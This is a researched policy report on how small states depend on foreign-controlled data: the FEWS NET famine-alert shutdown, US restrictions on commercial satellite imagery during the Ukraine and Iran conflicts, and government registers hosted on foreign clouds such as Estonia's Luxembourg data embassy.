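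Full projections took longer to resume. FEWS NET's *Food Security Outlook October 2025* for Somalia dates the previous full outlook to October 2024, with only short updates from July 2025 in between. The five-month shutdown therefore left Somalia without a new full outlook for a year.

The recovery would have been much slower if the staff had found other jobs. Tanya Boudreau, who leads FEWS NET's analysis team, told Michigan Public that "surprisingly, we lost very few people", and that a new analyst needs about six months of training. Many staff kept monitoring their countries informally while the project was suspended. Luis Ramirez, FEWS NET's technical lead for Latin America, had to reapply for his own job.

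### FEWS NET at the end of 2026

The State Department took over FEWS NET as the government dismantled USAID. The department did not answer questions in 2025 about the service's budget or scope, so outsiders have little idea how secure the funding is. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief June 2026* (2026) gave estimates for at least 25 countries and projected that 115 to 125 million people would need food aid in December 2026.

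Two months later, a brief of 14 August left out three of these countries, Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, and Somalia's page had no updates after July, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). The United States had already cut aid to all three. The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Need cannot have been the reason, since the June brief put all three among the eight countries with the most people in need. After former USAID officials and the Rockefeller Foundation objected, the department said reporting would resume in September. FEWS NET had also published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the autumn of 2025.

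FEWS NET was still issuing forecasts in November 2026, when it projected emergency conditions in parts of northern Ethiopia for early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026).

### What the shutdown measurably changed

The clearest measured effect is on the World Bank's estimates of world hunger. FEWS NET normally carries out three rounds of assessment a year, and the shutdown affected the February and June rounds. As a result, the Bank's preliminary estimate for 2025 used only one round, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026).

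Evidence about particular governments is much thinner. Guatemala's government posted the *Global Food Security Update* (2025) on its own food security website within FEWS NET's first season back. Its officials evidently wanted the reports, but this does not show what they did without them. In El Salvador, an association of about 125,000 small farmers had used the bulletins to advise its members. Its head told Context that losing the alerts would worsen crop losses, but this was a fear rather than a measured effect.

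In February 2026 Somalia's government activated its national preparedness plan for the first time, releasing US$50 million for an early response. The World Bank says that food security monitoring, including the same kinds of data that feed the Bank's own outlook, supported the decision. A missing report could delay such a decision, though nobody has shown that one did.

Much of the wider damage to hunger data has causes other than the shutdown. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, the main yearly count by the UN's food agencies and their partners, found usable data for only 47 of the 65 countries and territories it selected, its lowest coverage in ten years. It attributes the gaps to missing permission to collect or share data, lack of money and low priority. The World Food Programme carried out 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million, as humanitarian funding fell.

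These gaps can make hunger appear to shrink. The report's global total fell from 296 million people in 2024 to 266 million in 2025. More than 27 million of the 2024 total were in five countries and refugee populations, including Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, that have no data in the new edition. Nearly all of the apparent improvement could therefore come from missing data. In Malawi, the share of people covered by the national analysis fell by 17 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and in Zambia it fell by about 40 per cent.

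A World Bank article estimates that 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis in 2025 lived in countries without usable data. That is about one in eight, although the article also says "nearly one in three people", which is closer to the share of countries. Humanitarian data as a whole held up fairly well given the size of the funding cuts. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026), from the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, found that 68 per cent of the crisis data it tracks was available and up to date, which it called only a marginal decrease. But food security was the weakest of its six categories, at 46 per cent, according to the World Bank article.

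Many people feared in early 2025 that a famine would go unseen. Chris Newton of the International Crisis Group told the aid news service Devex, in *Will the world's next famine go unseen*, that there was a very high risk of several famines at once. He was right about the risk. In 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in two places, parts of Gaza and parts of Sudan, for the first time in a single year. These confirmations offer some reassurance about detection but much less about early warning, because by the time an area meets the famine test, people are already dying in large numbers.

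No study has separated the deaths or delays caused by the missing forecasts from those caused by the missing aid. This is hard to do because the main user of FEWS NET's forecasts stopped buying much of the food aid at the same time. In Somalia, WFP now feeds about 350,000 people a month on half rations, where US money once helped it feed 2 million, and an accurate forecast would not have replaced the lost food.

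### National committees and the Cadre Harmonisé

The national committees are the obvious substitute for FEWS NET, and they kept working when it stopped. In June 2026, FEWS NET warned that the region around Baidoa, Somalia, was at risk of famine until at least September. It then stopped reporting. In September, IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) reported that El Niño floods had created a new risk. By late November the danger around Baidoa had receded, according to allAfrica's *Famine Risk Decreases in Baidoa* (2026). Somalia's government and aid agencies therefore had a current assessment throughout the autumn.

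However, the committees partly depended on FEWS NET and lost an important contributor when it shut down. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reported in April 2025 that the loss had "crippled" the IPC's ability to gather data, which now looks too strong, since the IPC confirmed two famines that year. The Cadre Harmonisé is also short of data. In its March 2026 round, only two of 18 countries could collect fresh data, and some, such as Guinea-Bissau, have moved from two analyses a year to one.

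Switching from one system to another can also change the estimated number of people in need. The estimates for Somalia are close, with FEWS NET projecting between 5 and 6 million people in need in December 2026 and the IPC giving a figure of 5.3 million for October to December. The estimates for Afghanistan differ widely. FEWS NET put the number in need at between 6 and 7 million in June 2026, whereas the UN figure that NPR gave in August was 14 million. When the global report on food crises replaced FEWS NET's figures for Uganda with the IPC's, the change of method alone added 3.3 million people, according to the World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). A finance minister who saw only the two totals could wrongly conclude that hunger in Uganda had risen sharply.

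### Machine-learning forecasts of hunger

To estimate hunger where nobody has done a survey, engineers fit a formula that links existing survey measurements of how much people eat to rainfall, prices, conflict and other data. WFP's HungerMap Live works partly in this way, but it also draws on more than 300 analysts, according to JURIST's *UN launches new AI-assisted platform to monitor hunger risks worldwide*. *How a DSI Scholars Team Leveraged AI to Address Real-World Food Insecurity*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute, describes a prototype that Michael Puma and a student at Columbia University built after the shutdown. They built it from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps.

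The usual accuracy scores are a poor guide to whether such a model would help in a crisis. If 90 of 100 districts stay in the same phase over the next six months and ten get worse, a formula that always predicts "no change" is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every crisis. A model that catches six of the ten but raises eight false alarms is right only 88 per cent of the time, yet a disaster office would much prefer it. It is more useful to measure how many of the deteriorating districts a model catches, and how early.

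A good record is hard to establish because a successful warning can prevent what it predicts. Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, credits FEWS NET with alerting donors to Ethiopia's 2016 drought six months ahead, so that food was in place in time. He says nobody died, which is a strong claim for a drought on that scale. If he is even roughly right, comparing the warning with the number of deaths would have made it look like a false alarm.

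Losing FEWS NET also weakened the models that might have replaced it. The World Bank's statistical model lost two of the year's three rounds of FEWS NET data. HungerMap has WFP's own interviews, but the funding cuts reduced those by more than a quarter. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, argues that interviews with vulnerable families are the foundation for predicting any food crisis and that donors should protect them first. Bauer's agency would receive the money, but the World Bank's modellers, who use data rather than collect it, reach the same view about its importance.

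FEWS NET engineers tried to track East African herds by applying machine learning to daily satellite images. The satellites passed at noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so the images showed no cattle. Someone who knew herding could explain this at once, but a ministry that bought the finished count might have concluded that the herds had died or moved away. Dave English, a FEWS NET data engineer, also says that global models cannot account for shocks that are absent from their data, such as the loss of Ukrainian wheat and fertiliser exports.

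FEWS NET staff use language models to search thousands of old reports for links between events and hunger, and hope to give field analysts a tool that suggests assumptions. FEWS NET has an obvious interest in concluding that AI cannot replace it, but anyone building a rival would want the same 40 years of reports, which were offline for five months in 2025.

### Warnings a government would rather not hear

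There is a good argument for having a foreign agency judge a country's hunger, because governments often resist the word "famine", partly for fear of driving away investors. In 2021, after the UN warned of a human-caused famine in Ethiopia, the government accused UN officials of meddling in its internal affairs and expelled the IPC. De Waal told Michigan Public that UN agencies rely on the host government, which can manipulate the information they receive, and that many countries therefore value FEWS NET's independence. Sudan's government had also suspended its participation in the IPC by early 2025. The IPC still confirmed famine in parts of Sudan that year, so a government's obstruction does not always prevent a finding.

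A government's estimate of hunger in its own country has some of the same weakness as its opinion of its own creditworthiness, so donors want an estimate from someone with nothing to gain. A poor government that reports hunger honestly also benefits when an outsider confirms its estimate.

FEWS NET is independent of the countries it covers but not of the US government. In the summer of 2026 it had to stop reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who runs the charity Refugees International, thinks the administration did not want its own system to document the harm from its aid cuts. He is a critic of those cuts and offers no direct evidence of motive, and the State Department reversed the decision within weeks. Still, accurate figures from these three countries would have embarrassed Washington. A Somali official could not have known whether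 the reports had stopped because conditions had improved, money had run out or the figures were unwelcome.

The best protection is probably to keep two systems that depend on different governments, because Ethiopia can shut out the IPC and the United States can shut down FEWS NET, but neither government can easily do both. Ethiopia had no such protection in early 2025, when it lost FEWS NET after already expelling the IPC, and the Global Report on Food Crises still has no usable estimate for Ethiopia for that year. FEWS NET's forecast of November 2026 is one of the few outside assessments of hunger in the country, and Ethiopia would again have very little to replace it if the State Department changed its priorities.

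## Commercial satellite images and the suppliers' power to withhold them

FEWS NET went offline because its only funder stopped paying. Commercial satellite companies should be less vulnerable to this because they have customers worldwide, but most of the leading ones are American, and the US government both regulates them and buys a large share of their images. Two recent decisions in Washington cut off foreign users. Ukraine lost a source of images for about six days in March 2025, and customers of Planet Labs, a Californian company, lost up-to-date images of much of the Middle East for nearly four months in 2026.

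### Resolution and speed

A state without satellites can buy images from a company, get them from a partner government that has already paid, or download free ones from public space agencies. It needs images most where its officials cannot go, such as a coast cut off by landslides or the far side of a border. Murphy, in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*, describes how the charity Oxfam used them in Gaza. Its staff could not visit the water systems they were trying to keep running, so they used the images to check which ones were still standing and plan what equipment to bring in.

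An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, Planet's main daily service has pixels of about 3 metres, and the best commercial satellites have 30-centimetre pixels. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills less than a tenth of a Sentinel pixel, about one Planet pixel, or 90 of the smallest pixels. Sentinel images can show that a river has spread across a valley. Checking whether a particular bridge is still standing may take a sharper image, and even the sharpest will not show a cracked pillar under the deck.

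How soon a picture arrives depends on how often a satellite passes, whether clouds are in the way, and how quickly the supplier releases it. Planet has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land about once a day, which no other company matches, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). A two-week-old picture is good enough for judging a failed harvest but nearly useless for directing boats in a flood.

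### Software that reads the images

After a national disaster, there are too many buildings to check by eye. Jamaica has about 960,000, and at ten seconds each, one analyst would need about 2,700 hours to compare images of them all from before and after a hurricane. A team of 20 would need more than three weeks. AI software is much faster. Typically, one model outlines every building in a picture taken before the storm, and another checks the same spots in a picture taken afterwards and labels each building intact, damaged or destroyed.

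A government that buys a finished count of damaged buildings depends on foreign suppliers for the new and older pictures, the software, and the labelled examples used to train the model. The software is the easiest to replace. Anyone can use xBD, a collection of about 850,000 labelled buildings that American defence researchers released in 2019, to build a damage model. But its pictures came from the American company Maxar, so a government that trains its own model on xBD still depends on which disasters Maxar photographed.

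AI models that interpret satellite images are limited to what is visible from above. A house with a flooded ground floor looks undamaged if its roof is intact, and crowded metal roofs can merge into a single outline. Russia has painted the silhouettes of bombers on its runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, and a program that counts aircraft could easily count them as real.

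Free radar images allow a simpler method, which compares how strongly each patch of ground reflects radar before and after an event. Suppose that a patch's brightness averaged 10 units over 20 earlier passes and typically varied by 1, and that the first pass after an attack gives 7. A drop that large can indicate damage, but in a city with a million such patches, chance alone would produce it in several thousand undamaged ones. If the average over four passes after the attack is still 7, chance would produce such a drop in only about 20 undamaged patches. With a pass every six days, collecting four takes two and a half weeks. The investigative group Bellingcat used a tool based on Europe's Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf in 2026. Radar of this kind can reveal a flattened block but usually cannot show whether a bomb or a bulldozer flattened it.

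A ministry also has to know whether a satellite image is real. Amir Farhand, who founded the Australian mapping platform Soar.Atlas, told Murphy that the platform had tracked a "massive spike" in fake satellite images during the 2026 war. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Google paused its AI-generated satellite images that July after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected. Fakes pose little risk to a government that receives images directly from a satellite operator, but they do more harm when the operator has stopped releasing real ones.

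### How Washington can limit American images

Since 1992 every American operator of imaging satellites has needed a licence from the US government. Under these licences, the government can order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power called shutter control. CJR reported in May 2026 that the government had never formally used it.

The United States has restricted access to commercial satellite images both by buying them and by law. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. A 1996 law had already barred American firms from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. Regulators set the limit at 2 metres and also applied it to the Palestinian territories. They eased it to 40 centimetres in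 2020, long after foreign companies had begun selling pictures much sharper than the 2-metre limit allowed.

The American government can also ask companies to withhold images without ordering them to. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), some operators get as much as 59 per cent of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar who helped found the non-profit satellite venture Common Space, told Murphy that when a company's largest customer is also its regulator, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin".

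A US government request that a company withhold images can be worse for foreign customers than an order. Under the 2020 licensing rules, a restriction the government orders must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. When a company agrees to a request instead, those limits don't apply, and its customers have no order to challenge.

### Ukraine's lost access in March 2025

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs a portal for sharing commercial satellite images that the US government has bought. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that more than 55 partner countries use the portal and that Maxar was its main contractor. Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News that Ukraine lost access on 6 March 2025, after the Trump administration had paused intelligence sharing with the country. Ukrainian users received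 notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request", along with instructions to reset their passwords, according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025).

The suspension still let companies photograph Ukraine and sell images directly to its government. Ukraine also had suppliers outside the United States. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity had used donations to buy the army access to a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE, and France said during the suspension that it was still sharing its own intelligence. It is hard to judge from outside how much these sources made up for the suspended images, because Washington had paused the sharing of its own secret intelligence at the same time.

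Ukrainian users regained access to Maxar's satellite images by 12 March, the day after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*. The timing suggests that access to the images was part of the bargaining, or at least that Washington was willing to let it become part.

Ukraine is not small in the usual sense, since it has tens of millions of people and a long history of building rockets. But it had no satellite fleet of its own to replace the American images, and the American government could cut off access to them by changing a setting on some user accounts. Ukraine was also better placed than most of the portal's other users, because the suspension made headlines, rich allies offered help, and Washington wanted Ukraine's agreement to a ceasefire. A small island state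 that lost its account in a budget dispute would have none of these advantages and might wait much longer than six days.

### Planet's limits during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. A week later, the satellite company Planet began to hold back images. Its customers normally get new images almost at once, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). The company then tightened the limits twice in a month.

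| Date, 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Held new images for four days | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9 to 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days | Added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Stopped routine release indefinitely, including images taken since 9 March | Iran and the wider conflict region |
| Early July | Restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March | |

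The second change has a range of dates because Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) dates the company's notice to 9 March, while CJR dates it to 11 March. The July figure comes from Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). Planet did not publish the boundaries of the affected area. In March the delay applied from Egypt to the Gulf, and as far as Turkey and Djibouti, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). Рудич also lists gaps in coverage of Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Iran.

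Planet said it decided on the first delays itself after talking to experts inside and outside government. In April it told customers that the US government had asked all image suppliers to withhold pictures of the region. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported for Reuters that Planet would from then on release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Maxar, by then renamed Vantor, said that nobody in government had contacted it. The company had long reserved the right to limit who could order or buy pictures of places where American and allied forces were operating, and it applied that policy to parts of the Middle East.

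Some areas were still closed on 6 October, when the American reseller Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* told customers that the areas it could not supply had "shrunk significantly" since the limits were partly lifted in July. In November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reported on a New York Times account of restrictions over the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also described Planet's limits as current. Neither article makes clear whether Planet had imposed new limits or kept some of the old ones, and a customer in Beirut could not have planned for either. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, which could make such limits more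 formal and more frequent.

### Was there a good reason to withhold them?

The stated reason was to stop Iran from using the pictures to target American and allied forces and civilians. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a former US Air Force officer, told Murphy that Iran had little satellite capability of its own and that Western commercial images would be "enormously valuable" to it. Countries under attack sometimes want such limits too. In May 2024 Ukraine signed a memorandum with satellite companies to restrict distribution of pictures of its territory, fearing that Russia would use them.

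But Iran reportedly got targeting data from Russia and images from China, and in May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying them. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem, and guessed embarrassment explained the indefinite hold. In the first days of the war, images from Planet had helped reporters show that an American missile had probably hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing about 175 people.

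Lair guesses at the motive without offering evidence. Still, the argument about targeting is much stronger for a delay of days than for a hold of months, since a parked aircraft, unlike a water plant, can move.

### Gulf states, aid groups and journalists

The smaller Gulf states could inspect damage to their own ports and bases on foot, so the blackout hindered them less at home than it hindered outsiders. But to see a launch site in Iran or an oil slick in the middle of the Gulf, a Kuwaiti or Bahraini ministry had to use suppliers outside the United States, rely on whatever American officials chose to share, or ask Planet for an exception. Several Gulf governments may also have welcomed the limits, having detained dozens of people as they tried to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks. A shortage of images can make it harder for citizens to judge how much danger they are in, even when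 it suits their government.

The zone where Planet delayed its images included countries outside the fighting, such as Djibouti, which hosts an American base. Planet would have delayed images of a flood there in March by 14 days, the same as images of an air strike in Tehran. It might have made an exception, but a disaster office would have had to learn of the delay, apply and wait during the days when the images were most useful.

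The length of a delay determines what satellite images can still be used for. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, so even Planet's initial four-day hold would have made the images too late for that work. Oxfam could perhaps still plan water repairs after a four-day delay, but two weeks without water is itself an emergency. Estimates of rebuilding costs can wait months. In *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), published by GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, described the effect of the two-week delay mostly as a loss of certainty.

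Reporters found ways around the blackout, and governments could copy some of them. Iran published satellite pictures of its strikes on American bases, and the Washington Post checked these against the last pictures available from Planet and against blurrier European ones. The Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine, but genuine pictures from one side in a war can still mislead by omission. Older Planet images showed ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian set had left out. The Post counted a total of 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites.

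The Post could do this only because it still had earlier pictures. A government can prepare by storing recent pictures of its territory before a crisis, if its contract allows. A complete colour picture of Jamaica with 50-centimetre pixels would take up about 350 gigabytes, a tiny part of what the government's data centre can store.

### Buying from several countries

The most direct protection is an advance agreement with a second supplier under another government's law. It suits fast crises in small areas, such as an attack on a port or a collapsed dam, because it is the only remedy that offers fine detail within days. During the blackout, journalists bought high-resolution pictures from the French company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. At US$300 each, daily pictures of one city for a month would cost US$9,000. Even a very poor government could afford that, though covering a whole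 country every day would cost far more.

A supplier's nationality is not always obvious. CJR lists Finland's ICEYE among American image providers. Apollo Mapping, which sells Airbus images, is based in the United States, so buying French pictures through it may give less independence than buying them from France. Airbus also follows export controls and would not tell CJR its policy on pictures of the region. A Chinese supplier would be the most independent of Washington, but the sanctions of May 2026 show that using one can bring its own risks.

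Germany has bought something closer to a private supply. Planet (2026) announced that its German subsidiary would give the country's civil authorities exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity, with the data stored on European cloud servers. This guarantees Germany a place ahead of other customers and protects the pictures already delivered. But Planet still needs an American licence, so Washington could still limit new pictures. Most small states could not afford such an arrangement.

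### Free European data and the disaster charter

Europe's Sentinel satellites are the best free substitute, and they were useful throughout the blackout. The New York Times used their images to show the scale of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. The satellites are useful for crises that affect large areas, including floods, fires, crop failures and spills. They do not photograph each place every day, and the New York Times journalist Christoph Koettl told Murphy that he could not make out vehicles in their images. Abdel-Ghani describes a tool built in 2023 that combined European data with sharper American pictures to monitor destruction in Gaza. Without the American pictures, it is harder to tell what kind of building was hit, and with what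 weapon.

Free satellite data can also become unavailable. One of Europe's two Sentinel-1 radar satellites failed in December 2021, and its replacement did not reach orbit until December 2024. EU rules also allow restrictions on Sentinel data for security reasons. In the United States, the Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in the Landsat series, the main American source of free images, and has told NASA to study handing the programme to private companies. If private companies took over, governments that rely on Landsat could face the same limits as Planet's customers.

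In a sudden disaster, a government can call on the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, under which space agencies have shared images at no charge since 2000. Jamaica used it before Hurricane Melissa. Its members include the European, American, Chinese, Indian and Russian agencies, so no single government could easily stop it. The Charter also provides people to interpret the images, whom a small disaster office may need as much as the images themselves. But members give what they have available and owe no particular service. The Charter does not cover wars or droughts, so it would not have covered Gaza's water systems or Malawi's failed harvest of 2016.

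For slow crises, Digital Earth Africa is probably more useful. It turns free European and American satellite images into maps of water, crops and coastlines for the whole continent, so a ministry can see how a lake has shrunk over decades without processing thousands of images itself. It works better for monitoring drought than war, because its maps are no sharper than the free images and it cannot order a new picture of a particular place. African experts can check and improve the maps, but the programme would suffer if Landsat ended, and it keeps its data on an American company's cloud.

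### A satellite of one's own

Small satellites are relatively cheap. Kenya's Taifa-1, launched on an American rocket in 2023, cost about US$372,000. Satellites at that price generally capture less detail than Sentinel-2, whose images are free, so their main benefit is training engineers.

Even with a better camera, a single satellite would pass over any one place too rarely to follow a fast-moving crisis. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day. If it photographs a strip 20 kilometres wide, it needs about 2,000 daylight passes, or more than four months, to cover the 40,000-kilometre equator once. If it can tilt to look up to 500 kilometres to either side, it can photograph any chosen spot there about every three days, clouds permitting. That is often enough to map erosion or illegal logging, or to make a first assessment after an earthquake. A government following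 a flood or an invasion would need several satellites of its own or access to someone else's.

Sharing the cost is more realistic. Greer's Common Space plans a satellite for aid groups and journalists, and hopes to base it in a country outside American control. It still has to raise the money, find a host country and work out how to keep armies from misusing the images, so it would need its own policy on when to withhold them.

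## Government records and services on foreign clouds

Relief officials can see from a satellite picture that a street has flooded, but they need government registers to find out who lives there and how to send them money. Many small states now keep these registers on computers that belong to American companies. In 2022 this arrangement protected Ukraine's records from Russian missiles. In 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and some customers permanently lost their records.

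### What a government keeps in the cloud

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power and software over the internet from a provider that buys and repairs the hardware. The provider usually has better security staff than a small ministry could hire. Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions, each with several separate sites called availability zones. The zones can back each other up, so a fire or power cut at one should not interrupt the service. Christian explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) that customers have to arrange any copies of their data outside the region themselves.

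Bahrain, with about 1.6 million people, moved to the cloud earlier and more completely than most countries. *Bahrain's cloud-first success story* puts the share of the government's workload in the cloud at more than 85 per cent. Al Mutawah, who works for the country's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA), and Maxwell, who works for AWS, wrote the paper, and both had reasons to present the move as a success. On the AWS website, the iGA says the move cut its infrastructure costs by 70 per cent.

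Government services that share one cloud can fail together. Suppose that after a storm, a government wants to send US$500 to every poor household whose home is damaged. It needs the land register to turn damaged buildings into addresses, the population register to find the residents, the welfare roll to see who is poor, and the treasury system to pay. If the four systems run on separate machines that fail independently, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working that week, the chance that all four work is only 81 per cent. On one shared cloud with the same reliability, it is 95 per cent. But in the other 5 per cent of cases, the crisis team loses all four systems at once, probably along with the email it would use to organise a paper alternative.

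### Location, law and control

Officials tend to ask where their data will be stored. Location determines the servers' exposure to bombs, floods and local courts, but a foreign government may also have power over the company that runs them. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if the servers are abroad. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give prosecutors emails stored in Ireland.

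American officials need a warrant or a similar order to get a foreign ministry's files from a cloud provider, and the provider can challenge it in court. But the foreign government may never learn of the request. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened.

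Whoever holds the administrator accounts can also switch a service off. American sanctions generally bar US companies from serving people or organizations on the sanctions list, wherever the servers are. A Bahraini register on AWS machines in Bahrain was therefore exposed to attack from Iran, legal orders from the US government and decisions by Amazon.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia, with about 1.3 million people, runs nearly all its public services online, and some of its registers have no paper version. In 2007, a wave of cyberattacks disrupted government, bank and media websites. Estonia lost no information, but the attacks gave momentum to the idea of keeping copies abroad, according to *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, a page on the government site Luxembourg.public.lu.

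Estonia first tried a public cloud, which a company runs for many customers. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* describes a trial that Estonia and Microsoft ran together, using non-sensitive records such as the official legal gazette. The trial found that using a public cloud was largely compatible with Estonian law and feasible for selected services. Estonia still chose a different arrangement for its most important registers.

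On 20 June 2017 the prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement that lets Estonia keep its data and systems in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) lists natural disasters, large cyberattacks and power failures among the reasons for it. Euronews (2019) reported that Estonia moved four databases in early June 2019, including its land and business registers, and planned to move six more by September. The ten also include databases on the population, court files, taxpayers, pensions, identity documents and the treasury.

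Some registers could be copied in real time and others backed up periodically, according to the government's own fact sheet (e-Estonia, 2020). If a land office recorded 500 sales a day and lost its original register, a real-time copy would be missing almost no entries and a weekly one up to 3,500. The site can also run the most critical services, according to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*. A government with only a stored copy would have to find machines and software before anyone could look up an address.

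Estonia's government data site in Luxembourg has the same immunity as a physical embassy, although the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations was not written for servers. Luxembourg's police and courts may not search or seize the machines without Estonia's consent. Patrick Houtsch, who directed Luxembourg's government IT centre, told reporters that Estonia could have used a public cloud and that immunity was "the innovative part". No American company runs the site, so the US CLOUD Act has little application there. But the immunity depends on Luxembourg keeping its promise, and it does not protect the data from hackers or fire.

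ComplexDiscovery's *Luxembourg Info Agreement* (2022) reproduces the published agreement, which leaves the rent to be set in separate conditions and so does not show what the arrangement costs. Luxembourg provides working premises, but Estonia has to pay for the people who keep the copies up to date, which may well cost more than the rent.

Monaco copied the idea in July 2021 with an agreement to keep government data in Luxembourg. Its territory covers about two square kilometres, so a second data site at home would face the same floods as the first. Luxembourg is a good host because it is stable and has little reason to threaten the states whose data it holds. An island could make a similar agreement with any country it trusts that lies outside the path of its storms.

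### Ukraine's registers leave the country

Ukrainian law largely required government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the rules on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded. On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services, who later co-wrote the account of Bahrain's success, met Ukraine's ambassador in London. They listed the state's essential records, such as the population, land and tax registers. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland. Officials copied the data onto them, and couriers took them back out so the data could be loaded into the cloud.

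Sending the data in suitcases was much faster than using the internet. AWS said Ukraine's ministries, universities and companies had moved 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes, by that summer. Sending that much over a steady connection of one gigabit per second would have taken about two and a half years. Jamaica's government data centre can hold only 1,300 terabytes, but if it were full, moving its data over the same connection would still take four months.

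Microsoft also moved Ukrainian ministries' systems to data centres across Europe and provided its services free. In June 2022 it reported that an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data centre, but the government kept working because its systems were already spread abroad. The evidence comes from companies that profit from selling cloud services, though nobody seriously disputes that Ukraine's main digital services kept running. The legal change is the easiest part for a small state to copy, since it costs almost nothing and can take effect before a crisis.

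Ukraine's position was unusually favourable, because the United States was on its side and the cloud companies charged nothing. By March 2025 the US government was willing to block Ukraine's access to satellite images, although nobody has reported that it interfered with Ukraine's cloud services.

The copies abroad also did not end the danger from hackers. On 19 December 2024 an attack that Ukraine blamed on Russia shut down the justice ministry's registers, including those for births, marriages and property. People could not complete everyday transactions such as selling a flat. A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted the backups in Poland as well. The ministry restored the registers over about a month, so usable copies must have survived. If the claim was even partly true, the attackers had reached a backup in another country from the original registers. A copy is much safer if nobody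 can delete it using the accounts that run the original.

### The Gulf data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Bahrain's eGovernment authority (iGA, 2026) reminded residents that they could safely use online services for identity cards, births and deaths. The same day, objects struck an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire. About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

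AWS soon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. AWS expected a long recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre.

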